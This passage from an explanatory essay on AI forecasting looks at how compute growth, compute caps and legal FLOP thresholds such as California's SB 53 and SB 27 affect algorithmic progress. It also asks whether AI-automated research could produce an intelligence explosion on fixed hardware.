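Larger training runs can raise measured algorithmic progress by making known methods more valuable, and more compute for experiments can raise it by helping researchers find new ones. Gundlach and colleagues list *GATE* among the forecasts that assume smooth gains in efficiency at any level of compute. That is a little unfair, because spending on software research raises efficiency in *GATE*, so a fall in investment would also slow algorithmic progress. But *GATE* acknowledges in its introduction that its single measure of efficiency can't capture a known method becoming more valuable in a larger run.

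A shortage of chips would reduce both the number of experiments and the size of training runs. A legal cap on the size of a run would stop known methods from becoming more valuable as runs grow, but companies could still run unlimited smaller experiments. The cap could still prevent some discoveries because a technique may show its value only in runs that the cap forbids, as Gundlach and colleagues point out.

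Other proposals target research compute directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies shift computing capacity from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers, and that auditors check how they use it. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI-run research speeds up AI progress, by a year.

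### A forecast that ties progress to compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most explicit forecast of a slowdown. It forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research and development compute, which covers both training and experiments, also grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, according to estimates from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data.

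Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The function F turns effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments helps. A positive β means each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experiment compute than the last, because good ideas get harder to find.

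The forecast follows in four steps:

1. Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is steady only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
2. The growth rate of the time horizon is γ times the combined growth rates of A and C, where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute.
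3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, which grows at rate g, the horizon grows at rate γ·(1 + λ/β)·g.
4. Since the horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The simple forecast gives a much smaller effect. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year halves the logarithmic growth rate of compute but lowers that of effective compute by only 28%.

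Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ was constant. The models in each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope fitted the data fairly well, with γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the time horizon. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't regard the test as decisive. It can't show whether a very different architecture would change the slope, because both families are ordinary dense Transformers. The same data imply that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

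The dates come from OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025. These imply its compute will grow at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under the model, agents that can complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that can complete such tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests.

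Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rose from 7 to 14 months, a milestone then four doublings away would arrive 28 months late, and one eight doublings away would arrive 56 months late. The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data could make the delays much longer. Including it raised the researchers' estimated delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

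Progress in 2026 shortens at least one of these delays. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April, and its *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR could measure. A one-month horizon, which METR counts as about 167 working hours, is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If each doubling takes seven months, agents would reach it in spring 2028, around when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then hardly delay the one-month milestone, though it would still delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

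### What the compute-only model leaves out

The second equation has no term for researchers, whether human or AI. If compute for experiments is the only limit on discovery, adding even a million AI researchers would not speed it up. The model therefore rules out a software-only singularity, or an intelligence explosion on roughly fixed hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say so, and their dates apply only if one doesn't happen.

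Adding human researchers to the model changes the forecast only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year and labor given about two-thirds of the weight in the research equation, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This small difference supports leaving labor out of the model if labor means employees, but the support is much weaker if AI systems can do the work and their numbers grow many times faster. METR found that AI help had probably caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic, without faster growth in training compute. This suggests that labor was a real constraint, though the published evidence doesn't show how far the model is wrong.

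The model also leaves out scale-dependent techniques, since A multiplies compute equally at every scale. This affects the forecast less than it might seem, because the forecast uses only the historical ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth. That ratio already includes any gain that known methods got from larger runs, so the forecast accounts for the gain as long as it keeps growing at the same rate.

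The proportional rule does fail if compute stops growing, because it predicts no further progress. The second equation allows research to continue with a fixed number of chips. If β is 1, efficiency then rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. In the invented example, new methods would improve efficiency about 4.5-fold over five years of flat compute, instead of 32-fold. The forecast gain over those five years is therefore 243-fold if compute has no effect on algorithms, 32-fold if it affects only the value of known methods, and about 4.5-fold if it also affects the discovery of new ones.

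### Gains that accumulate during a pause

If large runs make known methods more valuable, a pause in scaling only postpones some gains. Forethought gives the example of a technique that saves a factor of 3 today but could save a factor of 100 if researchers discovered it later and used it with far more compute. Slower progress during a pause might therefore lead to faster progress afterwards.

How fast effective compute grows after a pause depends on what caused the pause. Suppose a law holds training runs at one size for five years while companies keep buying chips at the old rate. When the law ends, they can train with 1,024 times as much compute. In the invented example, the gains from older methods also rise by a factor of 7.6, so effective compute jumps about 7,800-fold. A forecaster who assumed that those gains don't depend on scale would expect a 1,024-fold jump. A cap on research's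 share of compute would leave a similar reserve, since a company could switch chips from serving customers back to training. A chip shortage would leave no reserve, so effective compute would go back to growing twelvefold a year once the shortage ended.

Something like this may have happened on a small scale at OpenAI in 2026, if its sudden fall in loss came from two years of delayed pretraining research and previously unused compute. But a company might not get these gains immediately. Methods tuned for small runs can fail in large ones, as the Kaplan rule did, so engineers would want to try several intermediate sizes before using 1,000 times as much compute. During the pause, they also could not have found techniques that work only above the cap. The 7,800-fold jump is therefore better treated as an upper bound on their gains soon after the law ended.

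### How long a cap would last

Some advocates of slower AI development want governments to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses one proposed international agreement that would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the cap would gradually lose its effect unless governments also restricted research on algorithms. The proposal calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but considers them necessary. Forethought replies that much of the threefold annual decline came from larger runs, which the cap would prevent, so the case for restricting research is weaker.

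The table shows how long a cap would last if a dangerous capability took 1,000 times more compute than the cap allows.

| Yearly gain in efficiency at the capped size | Years until a permitted run is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 1.3 | 26 |

Forethought's doubling times of 7 months with growing compute and 13 months with fixed compute correspond to gains of about 3.3x and 1.9x a year. The cap would last 6 years at the faster rate and 11 at the slower one. That is a substantial gain in time, but research would still eventually make the cap ineffective. The slowest rates in the table also exclude better data, which provided most of the progress in Patel and Han's fixed-scale experiments.

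A cap on run size could also lead developers to focus their research on models of the permitted size. At full speed, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in just under three hours, or about 3,000 such runs a year. Developers have never had a reason to put that much effort into improving models of one modest size, so past progress at fixed compute may understate what they would achieve under a cap. A limit on total research compute would address this problem better than a limit on single runs.

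The opposite policy is to keep scaling up while holding algorithms back. According to Forethought, *AI 2040*, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would raise the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to be difficult because larger runs make useful techniques easier to notice. Suppose a technique gives a 1.3x gain at 10^26 FLOP, small enough for poor tuning to hide. If its gain grew as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, it would reach about 60x at 10^32. No known technique has shown such growth over that range, but each increase in scale would still give researchers another chance to find techniques they had missed.

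backslashN raises a different problem for the same plan, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model now needs less than 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could train one in under four months at full speed. Scale-dependent gains make this slightly less worrying, because a published method would help a small cluster less than a large one. They don't help much if the method already works well at 10^25 FLOP.

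### The thresholds in current laws

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers must take safety measures, and don't forbid larger runs. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model, so a distilled model could fall below the threshold even if its teacher was far above it.

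*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares California's SB 53 with other laws. SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, while the European Union applies its strictest duties from 10^25 FLOP and can also designate smaller models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models had used more than 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen had used between 10^25 and 10^26. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 also used less than 10^26, so California's definition excludes many of the strongest models available. A company with at least one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer, but its models below the threshold don't count as frontier models.

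In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government, not as an amendment to SB 53. The threshold would apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. Anthropic also wrote that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

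Lowering a compute threshold tenfold offsets only a few years of algorithmic progress. Suppose a capability needed 10^26 FLOP when California's governor signed SB 53. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the capability will need about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026 and will fall below Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 around October 2027. If efficiency only doubles each year, it will need about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026 and stay above Anthropic's threshold until early 2029. At either rate, it fell below California's threshold as soon as algorithms improved. Slower progress at fixed compute would make revising the thresholds less urgent but still necessary.

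The California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check. Compute thresholds do well on the first criterion, because a company can calculate a planned run's FLOP in advance but can't be sure what the finished model will be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, advised regulators to update thresholds and complement them with other metrics. CSIS notes that the right threshold could also rise if models trained with 10^26 FLOP cause no serious incidents for long enough.

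SB 27, a bill introduced in California on December 8, 2026, would use the 10^25 FLOP threshold for stronger rules. It would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill, and they advised one of its sponsors. They worry most that companies could automate the research with models trained just below 10^25 FLOP, which might already beat older and larger models that had completed the waiting period.

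The concern depends on very fast progress or on frontier models only slightly above the threshold. If efficiency grew threefold a year, then after a six-month wait a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match an older one trained with 1.7 × 10^25. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, a rate Davidson has heard rumored, the new model would match one trained with 3.2 × 10^25. Neither figure is close to 10^26, but Anthropic has said that some of its 2026 models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP.

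A limit on pretraining loss would not require estimating algorithmic progress, but it would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, McCandlish wants governments to pay more attention to what models can do and how much AI takes part in its own development.

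## Whether AI research could accelerate on fixed hardware

A shortage of chips might not slow AI progress for long if AI systems took over the research. They could find better training methods, companies could use those methods to train better AI researchers, and the cycle could speed up without new hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) calls this a software intelligence explosion and argues that it could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months. Scale-dependent techniques weaken the case, because some of the past progress in algorithms may have depended on training runs getting larger, which would mostly stop on fixed hardware. How much they weaken it depends mainly on how people measured the progress.

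### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson expect that, soon after AI can fully automate AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. This increase would speed up progress once. Progress would keep speeding up only if better algorithms improved the automated researchers faster than new discoveries became harder to make.

Many models reduce this contest to one number, r:

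r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The growth rates are logarithmic, so if efficiency triples in a year while research inputs double, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. Each doubling of inputs then yields about 1.6 doublings of efficiency.

The research equation from the forecast of compute slowdowns shows why 1 is the threshold. With total research effort R in place of experiment compute, it is

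dA/dt = k·A^(1−β)·R^λ

where A is efficiency, k is a constant, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly discoveries get harder. Efficiency grows at a rate of k·R^λ/A^β, and if that rate was steady in the past, r equals λ/β. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling efficiency doubles research effort. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, growth fades.

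The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 17.5 years |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 years |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". The names exaggerate the difference between values of r just below and just above 1. Ten doublings take 5.9 years at r = 0.95 and 4.3 years at r = 1.05. But at r = 1.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 29 months, so it must stop applying before then.

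Eth and Davidson concluded from historical data that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which puts r above 1.

### Davidson's correction for larger training runs

If old techniques became more valuable as training runs grew, the numerator of the fraction is too large, and so is r. The forum post *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* concludes from the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a software-only explosion is unlikely or would be quite slow.

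In his November 2026 essay, Davidson accepts the direction of this objection but disputes its size. His example uses invented numbers for mixtures of experts, which reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Researchers discover the technique when training runs use 10^22 FLOP, then scale up a thousandfold and credit it with the full factor of 4. During an explosion on fixed hardware, they couldn't scale up, so they would get only the gain at the scale where they found it. Davidson puts that gain at 1.1, which is his value for 10^20. A power law through his two points gives about 1.8 at 10^22, so the example somewhat overstates the problem. Even with that correction, more than half of the gain, measured logarithmically, came from the larger runs.

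Davidson guesses, however, that AI companies compare each new model only with the previous year's methods. In his example, a company goes from 10^25 FLOP in 2025 to 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, a gain of about 3 times from the new methods. If the company had used the new methods on the old budget, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. Because the gain is only slightly smaller without the year's growth in compute, Davidson concludes that scale-dependent techniques probably would not slow an explosion significantly.

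The correction lowers r by 24%, a little more than the drop from 3 to 2.5 suggests, because the unrounded gain is 3.3 and r depends on logarithms. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.14, and one of 1.2 to 0.91. The second would then be below the threshold of 1, though crossing the threshold changes the forecast less than it seems to when r stays close to 1.

The invented numbers in Davidson's example probably make the correction too big for an ordinary year. In the example, tripling compute with the new methods helps as much as quadrupling it with the old ones. If both follow power laws with the same irreducible loss, the new methods must have a scaling exponent 26% higher. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer raised the exponent by 39% in the MIT experiments, and later changes to the Transformer barely changed it, so a 26% rise every year is implausible. If a year's gain instead grew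 with compute as slowly as the Ant Group's gain from mixtures of experts, a gain of 3.3 at the larger budget would be about 3.0 at the smaller one, and the correction to r would be about 9%.

But the calculation doesn't show whether anyone would have found the 2026 methods without a year of larger experiments. A smaller run with those methods only measures how well they work at the old budget. The calculation also relies on Davidson's guess about how companies measure progress. If a company kept comparing its models with a method from 2020, every year of growth in compute since then would inflate the result. And in his example the company has to extend the 2025 curve to ten times the compute of its largest 2025 run, where a small error in the slope could easily cause an error as large as the correction.

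Davidson asks companies to publish the data behind this comparison. The essential figures are the scaling curve for the old methods and the performance of the new methods at the old budget. Cunningham and colleagues similarly ask for efficiency estimates at several scales. In Davidson's example, a full-size test would take 10^25 FLOP, a third of the compute for the new model, but smaller runs would give an estimate using less. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, includes a case for making such data public.

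### Public estimates need a larger correction

Davidson's small correction applies to figures that companies keep private. Outsiders usually estimate r from long historical trends, which include many years of growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, use Ho's regression estimate that efficiency tripled each year. Based on growth in staff and chips, they assume that research inputs also tripled each year, which gives an r of 1.

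In the next table, inputs always grow threefold a year, and only the measure of efficiency varies. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the MIT results as progress of 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold in small runs. Forethought's rates come from its doubling times of 7 and 13 months.

| Source of the growth rates | Yearly gain with growing compute | Yearly gain with fixed compute | r before correction | r after correction |
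|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's invented example | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.83 |
| Forethought | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| Cunningham and colleagues' summary | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

The historical corrections cut r by roughly half. They are probably too large for a forecast, because they include the gain from scaling up a 2017 invention, and the rates at fixed compute come from training runs far smaller than those at the frontier. Forethought's rates also leave out gains from better training data.

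The corrected r matters for a more detailed test that Cunningham and colleagues propose. The simple model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. They replace this assumption with two measurable steps, and progress accelerates on its own if

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. With r at 1, the loop can sustain itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup from AI after Claude had gained about 16 points, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the speedup, and conclude that the loop was not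 yet strong enough to sustain itself.

If r is 0.58 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 15% to about 26% per point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that scale dependence also undermines the assumption that efficiency and compute add the same number of points. But they expect the benefit of each point to keep growing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A 26% threshold would therefore delay self-sustaining acceleration but might not prevent it.

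Uncertainty about the basic growth rates could matter more than any of these corrections. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole of training improves tenfold a year. If research inputs triple each year, r is 2.1, and reducing it in the same proportion as Forethought's rates still leaves 1.1. But research inputs may be growing much faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this compute as an input would raise the denominator and lower r.

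### Algorithms that need more compute to be useful

All these corrections assume that a new algorithm helps at least somewhat on existing hardware. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which it eventually stops helping. The usual model makes capability the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T:

C = A·T

Their alternative is

C = min(A, T)·T

in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company gets more compute. With arbitrary units, the two models give these results:

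| A | T | Capability under A·T | Capability under min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the alternative model, an explosion can't continue past the limit, whatever r was beforehand. AI researchers would keep improving the algorithms, but the improvements wouldn't make the next AI researchers better. The new methods would go unused until more chips arrived. The two models differ only in the third row, where algorithms have got ahead of compute, so past data can't show which model is right if compute has always stayed ahead.

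A limit this strict doesn't fit the evidence from small models. Patel and Han found a 44-fold gain over six years in runs that never exceeded 10^19 FLOP, all of it after the adoption of the Transformer. Better data accounted for most of the gain, but algorithms developed for much larger runs also helped at that scale. A softer limit is more plausible, in which each improvement adds less as algorithms advance without more hardware.

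Cunningham and colleagues raise an objection to their own model, which is that researchers may have developed techniques that suit large runs because they expected large runs. They had little reason to look for techniques they couldn't yet use, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers, whether human or AI, could look for methods that make better use of the hardware they have, as academic laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that people put their research effort where it is worthwhile, so a change in circumstances changes what they invent. If a historical calculation shows the rate of progress falling by half with compute held fixed, the rate might have fallen less had compute really been fixed, because people would have worked on other things.

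DeepSeek offers some support for the idea that AI research could accelerate on fixed hardware. US export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and Josephson notes that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and relied heavily on a mixture of experts, a technique whose gain grows with scale. Its efficiency at that scale doesn't show that DeepSeek could achieve similar gains in small runs.

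Automated AI researchers would start with a frontier company's hardware, so they would already have the full benefit of known scale-dependent techniques. They would lose only the further growth in that benefit, which makes fixed hardware less of a problem for an intelligence explosion than it first appears.

A small experiment gives a less encouraging result for redirected research. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train fastest. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People doing the same work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but they kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' results came from a single run on a problem that people had already worked on extensively, and newer models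 may do better. Still, the results show how AI could automate a lot of research on small models without starting a lasting acceleration.

### Too few experiments for too many researchers

Fixed hardware would also limit the experiments that AI researchers use to find new methods. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* asks how much faster progress would be with a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers. If they shared 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments, each would get 10^21 FLOP, or about twelve days on one H100. Pooling that compute for tests of 10^25 FLOP each would allow only a hundred tests a year.

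Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. This is true when an experiment needs a model of a certain ability, because a method that is twice as efficient can produce that model with half the compute. But testing a technique still takes a large run if the technique helps only when a run uses at least a certain number of operations, or enough chips for communication between them to become a problem. Scale-dependent techniques therefore tighten the limit on experiments, by an amount that depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs.

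Better judgment might partly make up for scarce experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far research labor can replace research compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive. In a November 2026 post, Davidson rejects the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster compute growth. He finds it more plausible that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were adding computing capacity, so neither Anthropic's acceleration nor Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's evidence of faster pretraining progress at OpenAI tests what would happen on fixed hardware.

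### New techniques at each level of compute

James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, suggests that researchers draw algorithmic techniques from many pools rather than one, and that each pool contains techniques that become worthwhile at a certain level of compute. When the largest training runs reach that level, a new pool opens, and researchers gradually explore it as more of them can afford runs of that size. On this view, past rates of algorithmic progress are less useful as a guide.

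The obvious effect is to lower forecasts of progress on fixed hardware. Some past discoveries came from pools that opened as compute grew, and with constant compute no more would open. Researchers would also use up the existing pools, so r would fall over time. An explosion might then begin with r above 1, quickly use up the newest pool and slow down. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

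The same picture could raise the estimate, because the next pool might be much richer than earlier ones. In Tillman's example, an explosion that begins after training runs have reached 10^32 FLOP could draw on many algorithms that are useless at 10^27. Progress at small scales would then be a poor guide to what AI researchers could find at the larger scale.

Tillman's argument is a better reason to be more uncertain about r than to raise the central estimate. Suppose a forecaster is sure that r is 0.8 and therefore rules out an explosion. After learning that pools differ a lot, the forecaster considers 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 equally likely. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that r exceeds 1 has gone from zero to one in three. A forecaster who had been sure that r was 1.2 would become less confident of an explosion, since the next pool could also be poor.

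Tillman gives two reasons to expect larger pools at larger scales. The human brain is mostly a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can. Organizing 10,000 people well also probably brings greater gains than organizing ten. Both reasons are analogies, and neither shows how fast AI researchers would find new training methods. Tillman regards the question as uncertain.

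Even with fixed hardware, a company can make its largest training run bigger by moving chips from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. A company with that split could make its largest run several times bigger, but it could do this only once and would then run fewer experiments to find new methods.

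Better algorithms might also make some large-scale techniques usable without more hardware. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs a model that can already solve some problems, and more efficient pretraining can produce such a model on the same chips. Techniques that depend on the size of the training run itself would still need a larger run. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would therefore be easier to sustain if the important undiscovered techniques needed capable models rather than large runs.
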